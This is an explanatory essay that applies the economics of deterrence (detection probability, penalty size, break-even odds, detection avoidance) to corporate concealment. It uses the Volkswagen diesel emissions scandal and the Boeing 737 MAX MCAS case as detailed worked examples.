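# Deterring companies from hiding what their technology does: detection odds, penalty size and executive liability

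## How the economics of deterrence applies to corporate concealment

The economics of deterrence studies how the prospect of punishment affects decisions to break the law. Its central idea, which dates to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, is that people weigh what they expect to gain from an offense against the punishment they risk, so a legal system can influence their decisions by changing that risk. Economists mostly neglected the subject after Bentham until 1968, when Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* restated the idea in modern economic terms. Several hundred articles have followed. Becker meant his analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offenses as much as robbery, and other scholars have since applied it to companies.

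Corporate concealment, one of the offenses that the economics of deterrence can describe, here means knowingly withholding or falsifying technical information that a regulator, or the company's own board, has a right to have. This definition excludes hazards that nobody in the company noticed, as well as ordinary trade secrets. A carmaker may keep its engine designs from its rivals, for example, but it owes the emissions regulator true test results. The best-known cases of concealment are Volkswagen's diesel engines and Boeing's 737 MAX. The question of how to deter concealment now also arises for the companies that train the most capable AI models, which know far more about those models than any government does.

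### The basic calculation

Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. A company's decision about whether to conceal something depends on three quantities.

The gain, G, is what the company expects to earn or save by concealing rather than disclosing. Often it is an avoided cost, as when a firm saves money by not installing pollution-control equipment (Polinsky and Shavell 2005, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*). If telling the regulator would have delayed a product by six months, G is the value of those six months, not the value of the product.

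The detection probability, p, is the chance that the authorities discover the concealment, prove it and punish it. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the chance of proof after discovery 80%, and the chance of punishment after proof 50%, then p is only 20%.

The penalty, F, is the company's total loss in that event, including compensation, repairs and lost sales as well as fines.

Multiplying p by F gives the expected penalty, which is the average loss per concealment if the company could repeat the gamble many times. The company conceals if

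G > p × F.

Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even detection probability, G/F. Below that value concealment pays, and above it concealment loses money.

Suppose a firm has a test result showing that one of its components wears out too early. A redesign would cost $100 million. If the firm hides the result and is found out, it will lose $400 million in all, and it puts the chance of that at 20%. The expected penalty is $80 million, which is less than the cost of the redesign, so the firm does better by hiding the result. To be deterred, it would have to put the chance of being found out above the break-even probability of 100/400, or 25%.

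| Situation | p | F | Expected penalty | Average result of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $400 million | $80 million | $20 million gain |
| Better detection | 30% | $400 million | $120 million | $20 million loss |
| Larger penalty | 20% | $600 million | $120 million | $20 million loss |

Raising either p or F by half has the same effect, and either change is enough to make disclosure the better choice.

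The break-even probability, G/F, is useful for analyzing past scandals. Outsiders can usually estimate roughly what a company saved and what it later lost, but they can almost never measure p, because nobody can count the concealments that stayed hidden. G/F partly gets around this by showing how likely detection had to seem before concealment became unprofitable. However, F here is the penalty the company actually incurred, and managers may have expected a much smaller one.

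Punishing innocent companies by mistake also weakens deterrence, as the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998). If an honest firm in the example faced a 5% chance of the same $400 million penalty, its expected penalty would be $20 million. Concealing would then add only $60 million to that.

### Penalties based on gain and on harm

A court can base a penalty on what the offender gained or on what the victims lost, and the choice has large effects. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared the two for acts whose harm exceeds their gain. Both deter such acts if courts hold every offender liable and measure gain and harm correctly.

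A penalty equal to the offender's gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. Suppose an offense brings in $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950. The offender keeps $50, so they commit the offense whether the victims lose $2,000 or $200,000. Under a harm-based penalty, the court would have to underestimate a $200,000 harm by more than $199,000 before the offense became worth committing.

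Polinsky and Shavell also modeled an imaginary population of one million people, with gains and harms spread evenly and independently between $1 and $100. They assumed that each person knows in advance what mistake the court will make. When the court could misjudge either measure by at most $1, gain-based penalties lowered social welfare (total gains minus total harms) by 32% from its best level, while harm-based penalties lowered it by less than 1%. Even when the court could misjudge harm by as much as $25, harm-based penalties lowered welfare by 4%, compared with 35% for gain-based penalties.

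Concealment makes the problem with gain-based penalties worse, because detection is uncertain. If the firm in the invented example only had to hand back its $100 million when caught, a 20% chance of detection would mean losing $20 million on average and keeping $80 million. Taking away the profit deters only when detection is certain. Otherwise, the penalty has to equal the gain or harm divided by the probability of detection, to make up for the cases that go undetected.

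Hiding a test result may hurt nobody if the component holds up, or it may kill hundreds of people if the component fails. The law can punish the company only after an accident, or it can punish the risky act itself. In their 1998 survey, Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. If detection is certain, a $10 million penalty for each spill and a $1 million penalty for each use of such a tank give the owner the same incentive, but the smaller penalty is easier to pay. By the same reasoning, a regulator could punish a company for withholding a safety test without waiting for a crash, provided it could estimate the risk.

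### Small chances and very large penalties

If only the product of p and F matters, a government can reach the same expected penalty with many combinations of the two, some much cheaper than others. Inspectors, prosecutors and courts use up resources, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the treasury. Becker concluded that, if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, society loses least by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the punishment to match. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 survey, a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance both come to an expected $1,000, but the larger fine needs less spending on enforcement.

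For the firm with the bad test result, a 2% chance of losing $6 billion, a 30% chance of losing $400 million and a 96% chance of losing $125 million all have an expected cost of $120 million.

Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high, which would make convictions harder to get and wipe out the savings on enforcement. In *Detection Avoidance* (2006), the law professor Chris Sanchirico writes that Becker's prescription survives more as a theoretical baseline than as practical advice. It rests on assumptions that are doubtful for companies.

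One assumption is that firms are risk neutral, meaning that they treat a 2% chance of losing $6 billion exactly like a bill for $120 million. A risk-averse firm would pay more than $120 million to remove the risk, and Becker showed that such an offender responds more to a given percentage increase in the penalty than to the same percentage increase in the probability. The reverse is true of an offender who likes risk. Becker thought that offenders did like risk, at least over the usual range of punishments, partly because early studies of seven felonies found a stronger response to the odds than to the sentence. Those studies covered crimes like robbery and car theft, so they don't show how corporations respond.

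Another assumption is that the offender can pay: a $6 billion penalty means little to a firm worth $1 billion.

Deterrence also depends on the probability of detection that a company perceives, and Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) start from the finding in criminology that perceived risk often differs substantially from true risk. Underestimating the probability by one percentage point weakens deterrence most when p is small. If the true chance is 2% and managers believe it is 1%, they put the expected cost of the $6 billion penalty at $60 million instead of $120 million, and they conceal. If they believe a 30% chance is 29%, the expected cost of the $400 million penalty is still $116 million, and they disclose. A 2% chance of detection also produces few cases from which managers could learn the true odds.

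Finally, the calculation treats the company as a single person who benefits, makes the decision and pays the penalty, which is plainly false when someone in the company hides something from its board.

### Why concealment is a special offense

In the standard theory, the government sets p by hiring more or fewer inspectors. Sanchirico objects that this ignores what offenders do to avoid being caught, such as shredding documents, not taking notes and lying to investigators. He calls this detection avoidance.

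Concealment is unusual because the offense and the cover-up are largely the same act. A company that withholds a test result breaches its duty to disclose and also hides the evidence of that breach. The more effectively it conceals the result, the lower the probability of detection, p, becomes.

Victims can do little to expose this kind of concealment because it is hard for them to notice. A worker paid less than the minimum wage can see it on the payslip, but a driver cannot tell from behind the wheel whether the car's exhaust matches the figures filed with the regulator. Becker suspected that enforcement works better where offenses come to light quickly, and he expected minimum-wage laws to do better in this respect than antitrust law or utility regulation.

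Regulators also often depend on companies to run their own tests and report the results, which makes the company under scrutiny the main source of evidence about its own conduct. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, the political scientist John Scholz (1997) observes that a firm can take advantage of a cooperative inspector by exaggerating what it has done to reduce harm and disguising how far it falls short of the rules.

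A larger penalty also gives offenders reason to spend more on avoiding detection. In an example from Sanchirico, an offender facing a $100,000 fine would pay up to $1,000 to lower the chance of detection by one percentage point. If the fine doubled, the offender would pay up to $2,000 for the same reduction.

A $600 million penalty was enough to deter the invented firm when the chance of detection was 20%. If the firm spends $20 million on better hiding and cuts that chance to 10%, its expected penalty falls to $60 million. Adding the cost of hiding brings the total to $80 million, so concealment is profitable again. The penalty would have to exceed $800 million to restore deterrence, and at that level the firm would have reason to spend still more on hiding. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best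 one when offenders can spend money to avoid detection.

Sanchirico argues that a separate penalty for covering up deters some cover-ups but gives those who still attempt one a reason to hide that as well. He would put more of the effort into making hiding less productive. If employees have reason to keep their own copies of documents, perhaps to bargain with prosecutors, then destroying the official copies achieves less. This approach seems especially apt for corporate concealment, where those copies may be the only evidence an inspector can find.

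### From a single offender to a company

Economists extended deterrence models from individuals to firms with little discussion. The 1998 survey, for example, describes its offender as "an individual (or a firm)". Scholz lists the assumptions behind the early applications to corporations: companies are fully informed and pursue their own advantage, the law defines misconduct unambiguously, legal punishment is the main reason companies comply, and enforcement agencies detect and punish as well as their resources allow. After two decades of testing such models, he had come to think these assumptions hold for only a small, though important, part of corporate behavior.

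Some of Scholz's objections have less force against concealment than against other corporate offenses. He stresses that much corporate harm comes from busy managers overlooking risks they would have wanted to avoid, but concealment is by definition knowing, so someone had the chance to weigh the consequences. The calculation can also apply when legal punishment isn't the main incentive, because F can include lost customers. Ambiguity is a harder objection to answer. The company may dispute whether a regulator had a right to a particular piece of engineering data, and a manager who thinks the duty is unclear will estimate a lower p.

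The assumption of full information fails completely when the company's own board does not know what is being hidden. When a company hides something from a regulator, the company as a whole keeps the gain and bears the penalty, so G and F are still the right quantities to compare. But an employee or executive who hides something from the board compares a private gain, such as a bonus or a project that survives, with a private loss, such as dismissal. The two kinds of concealment often occur together, because directors cannot tell a regulator what they do not know.

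Suppose a project manager has the bad test result and will lose a $200,000 bonus if the board hears of it now, or a job worth $500,000 if the board finds out later. The manager does better by hiding the result if the chance of discovery is below 40%. At 20%, the expected loss from hiding it is $100,000, so the manager keeps quiet. If the government doubles the company's penalty to $800 million, the company's expected penalty becomes $160 million, well above the $100 million it saves, and the board would want the result disclosed. But the manager would still keep quiet, because the larger penalty doesn't change the manager's own expected loss.

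The larger penalty reaches the manager only if the board passes it on. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a firm facing the right expected fine will want to do this through monitoring and employment contracts, because its position toward its employees is then much like society's toward a single offender. But they acknowledge that a firm can punish employees only through pay and dismissal, which may not be enough to control someone with much to gain.

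## Volkswagen: what emissions cheating gained and what it cost

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that reduced their pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. The case is unusually well documented for one of corporate concealment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted as true a long statement of facts in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. It has also given a figure for what the scandal cost it, so the penalty, F, is fairly clear. The gain, G, is much less clear because estimates of what the company saved on equipment differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on which cars they include.

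### How the software worked

In 2005 Volkswagen decided on a major campaign to sell diesel cars in the United States, where limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful air pollutants, were about to tighten. The strictest limit was 31 milligrams per kilometer, about a sixth of the European limit, according to a March 2016 statement in which Volkswagen defended itself against a shareholder lawsuit. Reducing NOx in a diesel engine tends to worsen something else, such as fuel consumption. The supervisors of engine development realized they could not design a diesel that would both meet the new limit and attract enough American buyers.

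A carmaker cannot sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own for California. The carmaker must submit test results with its application, and must describe and justify every feature that changes how the emissions controls work under particular conditions. A feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a valid justification, such as protecting the engine, is a "defeat device," and the EPA refuses to certify a model that has one. The regulators therefore had a clear right to know about Volkswagen's software.

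Official tests took place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, and followed a published schedule of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected that schedule, it ran the emissions controls at full strength, and the car met the limit. At other times it cut the controls back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. In the larger 3.0-liter engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed, the software reduced the dose of a urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. The smaller dose let owners drive further between services and allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk.

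Some engineers objected in 2006. That November, a supervisor heard what the software was for, decided to go ahead with it, and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

Six years later the software began to cause breakdowns. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it could take. Two senior supervisors heard this explanation and told the engineers to destroy the document that illustrated it. The engineers then made the cheating more precise by having the software also check the steering angle, since nobody turns the steering wheel of a car on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during routine maintenance and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

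Volkswagen hid the software from the EPA and CARB, from the customs officials who admitted the cars, and from buyers, to whom it advertised "clean diesel". Whether the engineers also hid it from the company's board is in dispute. Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* maintains that members of the management board learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. The SEC, the American financial regulator, alleged in a 2019 complaint that the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and other executives learned of it at a meeting with engineers in November 2007.

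### How road tests exposed it

Regulators had little chance of finding the software with the tests they used. They spot-checked carmakers' results in their own laboratories, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Taking stock of the VW settlement agreement*, but did not test passenger cars in normal driving before a collaboration that CARB began in 2013.

That collaboration was with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization that wanted to measure the on-road emissions of European diesels sold in America. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), roughly a third of the budget the university had proposed.

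For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment that measured their exhaust as they drove. The cars followed set routes in California, and one also covered nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Two of the three also underwent laboratory tests at CARB, so their road and laboratory emissions could be compared, according to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. On the road, one of the two Volkswagens in the study emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times, WVU Today (2015) reported. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, later wrote that "serendipity played a major role".

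The study found a problem but not its cause, and Volkswagen took advantage of this for almost eighteen months. Some employees learned of the results in March 2014, and senior supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own. In October 2014 Volkswagen's employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. In December the company offered to recalibrate the cars, but further tests by CARB found that this did not reduce emissions enough. In March 2015 Audi assured CARB that its 3.0-liter cars did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the next year's models about a day later.

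The regulators then threatened to withhold certificates for Volkswagen's 2016 models. In response, supervisors approved a script that would hide the software from CARB at a meeting on August 19, 2015. An employee disobeyed instructions to follow it and revealed at the meeting that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18. The company still denied that its 3.0-liter engines contained forbidden software, which Audi admitted only in November. As the September admission approached, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

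### Estimates of the gain

The best-known estimate of what Volkswagen saved by cheating came from the financial commentator Storbeck, in *Dirty money*, less than two weeks after the EPA's announcement. Carmakers relied on one of two main technologies to remove NOx, and meeting the American standard probably required both. The extra cost was around €400 per car, according to ICCT data, or €4.3 billion over six years for the 10.8 million cars that Volkswagen said were involved worldwide. Storbeck presented this as the most Volkswagen could have saved. If only the 482,000 cars then known to be in the United States needed the equipment, the saving was less than €200 million.

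The larger figure assumes that Volkswagen would otherwise have fitted American-standard equipment to cars it sold elsewhere, which is doubtful. About 8.5 million of the affected cars were in the European Union, according to the *Litigation* note to Volkswagen's 2017 accounts, and the limits there were looser. Volkswagen still argues that the software was unlawful only in the United States.

Both figures also leave out the effect of cheating on sales. They are based on the assumption that Volkswagen would have sold the same number of cars at the same prices with the extra equipment. But the supervisors turned to cheating because they thought a diesel that met emissions rules would not attract enough American buyers, and they knew Volkswagen could not legally sell the cars as built. Newman and Cianciolo (2015) pointed out in *The VW scandal could cost car owners $5,000* that customers also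 paid more for "clean diesel" cars.

Storbeck's profit figures allow a rough check on how much this matters. He estimated that Volkswagen made €12.1 billion in operating profit on all the affected cars, or about €1,100 each. If Volkswagen had been honest and lost all 482,000 of its American sales as a result, it would have given up around €540 million at that average profit. That figure could be too high, because some of those customers would have bought a gasoline Volkswagen instead. It could also be too low, because operating profit is calculated after subtracting fixed costs, many of which Volkswagen would have had to pay even without those sales.

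In 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1.0 billion over 10.7 million vehicles. Volkswagen's *Litigation* note for that year splits the fine into a €5 million penalty and €995 million of forfeited economic benefits. This official figure for the benefit comes to about €93 per car, less than a quarter of Storbeck's figure. A separate fine on Audi consisted of another €5 million penalty and €795 million of forfeited benefits. Almost all of each fine was therefore disgorgement, an order to give up the profits of wrongdoing.

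Volkswagen may also have saved money on its borrowing. DW's *US SEC files suit against Volkswagen* (2019) reported that the company issued more than $13 billion of bonds and other securities in the United States from April 2014 to May 2015. The SEC alleged that investors gave Volkswagen better terms, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because they did not know about the emissions problem.

Economists have studied the diesel market more closely than what Volkswagen gained by cheating. Miravete, Moral and Thurk (2016) used Spanish registration data to model how buyers choose between cars, and found that European emissions policy had promoted diesels. A similar model could in principle be used to estimate how many sales Volkswagen would have lost by complying, but they studied how policy affected the industry.

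### Tight standards and competition

The more it costs a company to obey the rules, the more it gains by cheating, so a stricter standard can make misconduct more attractive if nothing else changes. Sunil Chopra and Kejia Hu tested this idea with roadside sensor readings of emissions from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen’s Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) reports their estimate that each 1% tightening of the NOx standard raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%. Competition also raised it, but the combined effect of rivalry between similar models and rivalry across the whole market was only about half as large.

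Carmakers in the data tended to meet the standard on expensive cars, where the profit margin could absorb the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about losing some acceleration. They fell short on cars where compliance would have taken a large share of the profit margin or annoyed customers who wanted power. This pattern fits the economic theory of crime well. In the researchers' model, doubling the NOx limit reduced misconduct by 9–11%.

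*The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non‐compliance* (Hu, Chopra and Chen, 2021), a later version of the work, covered 148,837 vehicles from 42 carmakers. It used regression discontinuity to look for a jump in emissions above the limit when a new standard takes effect. The results supported the claim that tighter standards cause more non-compliance when monitoring is ineffective. Carmakers with closer competitors or less advanced emissions technology complied less.

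Neither version measured concealment directly. A car that pollutes more on the road than the standard allows may contain a defeat device, or its maker may have legally designed it to do well in the laboratory. Volkswagen argued that every carmaker's emissions differ between the laboratory and the road. The research supports the claim that costly standards without monitoring lead to dirtier cars more strongly than the claim that they lead to fraud.

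### The penalty as it looked beforehand

By 2015 the Clean Air Act allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per vehicle, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars. Past offenders had paid a tiny fraction of that rate. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative listed the main earlier settlements:

| Company | Year | Violation | Vehicles | Settlement per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 1995 | Excess carbon monoxide with the heating or air conditioning on | 470,000 | $96 |
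| Ford | 1998 | Vans tuned for fuel economy, with excess NOx | 60,000 | $130 |
| Honda | 1998 | Diagnostic system altered so that it missed engine misfires | 1,600,000 | $167 |
| Seven truck makers | 1998 | Excess NOx in normal driving | 1,300,000 | $770 |
| Hyundai and Kia | 2014 | Overstated fuel economy | 1,200,000 | $292 |

At these rates Volkswagen would have owed between $46 million and $371 million for its 482,000 cars. The company said in a March 2016 statement that, until the EPA's announcement, it had expected fines in a similar range, in the tens of millions or low hundreds of millions. It cited a 2014 case, apparently Hyundai and Kia's, in which the fine alone came to no more than about $91 per car. That case came after the engineers chose to cheat in 2006, when the only precedents on the list were from the 1990s.

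### What Volkswagen paid

In the first big settlement, in June 2016, Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion over the American cars with 2.0-liter engines, or about $29,000 per car. An estimated $10 billion was for buying cars back, because Volkswagen had no way to repair them fully. Another $2 billion was for electric-vehicle infrastructure and related programs. The agreement did not cover the roughly 85,000 American cars with 3.0-liter engines.

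In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods with false statements. It accepted a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Prosecutors based the criminal fine on an estimated loss of $8.5 billion, after halving their original estimate to allow for the risk each side would face at trial. Under federal sentencing guidelines, they multiplied this by two to four, partly because of the company's size and the destruction of evidence, which gave a range of $17 billion to $34 billion. The Justice Department then took about 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation and credited Volkswagen with the $11 billion it had already promised to car owners and a pollution fund.

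In January 2025 a company spokesman put the total cost at about €33 billion, according to a news agency report carried by CarSifu's *Dieselgate* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Volkswagen EVs Outsell Tesla in Europe a Decade After Dieselgate* (2025) gave €32 billion for fines, legal fees and recalls. Volkswagen recorded only another €0.1 billion of expenses in 2025, but the total could still grow. Investors were claiming about €8.6 billion at the end of that year, and in February 2026 the company faced a new indictment in Paris, which it contests.

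The $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties and the two German fines make up less than a fifth of the €33 billion. Most of the rest went on buying back or repairing cars, compensating people and paying lawyers. The American penalties come to about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 American vehicles, a fifth of the maximum under the Clean Air Act alone.

The €33 billion leaves out damage that is harder to measure. Volkswagen lost 46% of its market value, or $42.5 billion, in the scandal's first two months, according to Fortune (2020). Adding this to the total would double-count part of the fines and repairs, because the share price fell partly in anticipation of them. Bachmann (2019) estimated that the scandal also cut the annual sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%. Volkswagen did not bear that loss, so it counts as part of the harm rather than part of F.

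### The break-even probability

The table divides each estimate of the gain by each version of the penalty, converting at $1.12 to the euro, roughly the rate in late 2015. A figure above 100% means cheating paid even if the company was certain to be caught.

| Estimate of the gain | Penalty under precedent ($46–371 million) | Statutory maximum ($18 billion) | Actual cost (€33 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
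| Equipment saved on US cars: €0.19 billion | 58% to over 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Benefits forfeited in Germany: €1.8 billion | Over 100% | 11% | 5% |
| Equipment saved on all cars: €4.3 billion | Over 100% | 27% | 13% |
| All operating profit on the cars: €12.1 billion | Over 100% | 75% | 37% |

With Storbeck's figure of €4.3 billion for the gain and the actual cost of €33 billion, the break-even probability of being caught at any time during the scheme is 13%, or about 2% a year over seven years of sales. It is about 14% with the €30 billion total that some reports use. A company that expected to lose €33 billion would therefore have needed to be very confident of keeping its secret, and even more confident if the true gain was smaller than €4.3 billion.

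Under the fines in earlier cases, the result is almost the reverse. The saving of €400, or about $450, per car was larger than the fine per car in every earlier case except the truck makers'. But the first column leaves out repairs. If regulators had also made Volkswagen install the missing equipment, at the same $450 per car, and had added General Motors' $96 fine, being caught would have cost it $546 per car, and the break-even probability would have been 82%. Cheating would then have lost money if detection was certain, but it would still have been profitable at any lower odds a manager was likely to imagine. Volkswagen said it had expected to solve the technical problem in the usual way, and a November 2014 memo to Winterkorn mentioned a cost of only about €20 million for the diesel issue in North America.

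Storbeck concluded from the fall in the share price that cheating doesn't pay. It didn't pay for Volkswagen, but it could have looked profitable in 2006, even to a company that foresaw the possibility of disaster. Such a company would have had to weigh the chance of escaping detection and the chance of a mild penalty. If it thought that being caught would cost €0.1 billion nine times out of ten and €33 billion the tenth time, the average penalty it expected was about €3.4 billion, less than the €4.3 billion saving.

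### What managers believed

The calculation is not evidence that anyone at Volkswagen made it. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative wrote that the company thought its chances of getting caught were slim and the likely penalty manageable. There is some support for the claim about the penalty. Volkswagen has repeatedly said that the costs it expected in 2015 were similar to those in earlier cases, and that an American law firm had advised it about how such cases ended. But Volkswagen was defending itself against investors who said it should have warned them, so it had an incentive to describe the expected penalty as small.

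In April 2014, however, members of the task force handling the regulators' questions briefed a supervisor on what might happen if the Americans discovered the device, including fines per vehicle that the statement of facts describes as "substantial". They may have been thinking of the legal maximum rather than the precedents. There is even less evidence about how likely detection seemed. The instruction not to get caught suggests that the supervisor thought detection was possible and would be damaging, but it doesn't indicate how likely the supervisor thought it was.

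It is also unclear whether the people who decided to cheat considered the company's gain. Fortune (2025) reported that French prosecutors cited a 2021 experts' report, which concluded that Volkswagen had followed a "cost-benefit" strategy "approved by management". Volkswagen contests the accusations and says that a group below the management board changed the software because they could not otherwise finish the engine on time and within budget. If so, those people were weighing a failed project against the risk to themselves, and might not have considered a larger corporate fine.

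Volkswagen faced a different choice when it lied in 2014 and 2015, because it had already sold most of the cars. Confessing meant paying the penalty for certain, while lying offered some chance of avoiding it. Suppose that lying would make the eventual penalty 10% larger. Ignoring profit from further sales, lying was still the better bet unless the chance of being caught was above 1/1.1, or 91%. This threshold is the same whether the original penalty is $100 million or $18 billion, so the supervisors' persistence is little evidence of which they expected. For the same reason, a larger penalty would not have changed the threshold unless the company could reduce it by confessing.

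## Boeing: what hiding the 737 MAX flight-control change gained and cost

In November 2016, two Boeing pilots realized that a flight-control system on Boeing's new 737 MAX airliner could act at much lower speeds than the company had told the officials who set pilot training. They did not tell the officials, and airlines received manuals that left out the system. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

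Boeing and the prosecutors agreed that Boeing gained $243.6 million, whereas estimates of Volkswagen's gain vary greatly. The victims' families disputed whether a fine should depend on Boeing's gain at all.

### What Boeing changed and whom it told

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient plane. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), whose statement of facts Boeing has accepted as true, reports that the MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and made the plane's nose pitch up in sharp turns at high speed. Passenger flights would not normally include such turns, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to approve the plane because of the pitch-up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal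 part of the tail.

As first designed, MCAS could act only during that kind of turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, so MCAS could act at nearly any speed the plane flew, including around takeoff and landing.

One group at the FAA decides whether a plane is airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training pilots need to move from an older version of a plane to a new one. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS acted only in high-speed turns. Boeing later told the airworthiness staff about MCAS's wider range but did not tell the training group. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose "Level B" training for the MAX, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. "Level D" would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator.

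On November 15, 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them of the change. Until then, they had passed on outdated information in good faith. A week later, Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from the training group's draft report, arguing that it acted outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January. The final report, issued in July 2017, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. A jury later acquitted Forkner of fraud, but Boeing has accepted responsibility for what its employees did.

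### What the company gained

Cheap training gave airlines that already flew 737s a reason to choose the MAX over a competitor's plane, because simulators cost millions of dollars each and pilots can't fly passengers while they are away training in one. Level B training was one of Boeing's objectives in designing the plane. Managers told engineers that their designs could not require more demanding training, according to a Reuters report in City A.M.'s *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle U.S. criminal probe*. Boeing also reportedly promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training, which would come to $200 million on an order of 200 planes.

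One technical pilot wrote in 2014 that nothing could be allowed to jeopardize Level B. Another wrote that if Boeing lost it, the blame for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars" would fall "squarely on my shoulders". He feared for his own standing at Boeing, and a corporate fine does not address that private motive.

The official figure of $243.6 million is what Boeing saved by not having to put simulator training in place, according to its own assessment of the cost. As an estimate of G, this is too low if airlines cared a great deal about training, because it leaves out the profit on any orders Boeing would have lost to its rival. But it may be too high, because honesty might not have led to simulator training. The training group might have heard about the wider range, added a page on MCAS to the manuals, and kept Level B. If the pilots thought there was an even chance of that,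 the expected gain from hiding the change was about $122 million.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States on January 7, 2021. On the same day they filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a deal to suspend the charge and eventually drop it if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* gave a total of $2.51 billion, of which the fine was less than a tenth:

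- $243.6 million as a criminal fine
- $1.77 billion for airlines that had lost money when regulators grounded the MAX, minus whatever Boeing had already paid them
- $500 million for the families of the dead

Boeing had not reported itself, so it received no credit for self-reporting. It received partial credit for cooperating, which it began only after frustrating the investigation for six months. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. They had concluded that senior managers did not facilitate the deception, and they gave weight to the fact that other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness staff about the change.

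In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. It said Boeing had failed to extend its anti-fraud controls to its factories, but did not accuse the company of lying again about MCAS. Boeing had disclosed that April, for example, that employees at a South Carolina plant had stamped work on the 787 airliner as complete when it was not. Boeing relies on such stamps when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is airworthy, so false stamps can make that certification false.

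The breach allowed prosecutors to revive the original charge, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to it that July. The deal, set out in the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), doubled the fine and added three years of probation. At an October hearing, the department defended the deal as "the best the government could do", while families called it "rotten", according to Law360's *DOJ Tells Judge Boeing Plea Is The Best The Govt Could Do* (2024).

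Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected to a provision about diversity in choosing the monitor and to the court's small role under the deal. The families had wanted him to reject it, but Fortune (2025) reported that the delay helped Boeing. The company could now challenge the government's reasons for charging it, and prosecutors had to negotiate again. On May 29, 2025, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), under which the department would drop the charge.

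| | DPA, 2021 | Plea, 2024 (rejected) | NPA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, minus the $243.6 million already paid | Same as the plea |
| Families | $500 million | Amount left to the judge | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Compliance and safety spending | No set sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside oversight | None required | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant hired by Boeing |
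| Conviction | No | Yes | No |

The non-prosecution agreement required Boeing to commit about $1.14 billion in new money. Only $243.6 million of that was a fine, and $455 million was to be spent within the company. The agreement barred the Justice Department from prosecuting Boeing even if the judge refused to dismiss the charge.

O'Connor dismissed the case on November 6, 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. He also doubted that a consultant chosen by Boeing would fix problems the company had failed to fix under the DPA. He concluded that he had no power to refuse, because the prosecutors had not acted in bad faith and had given more than empty reasons.

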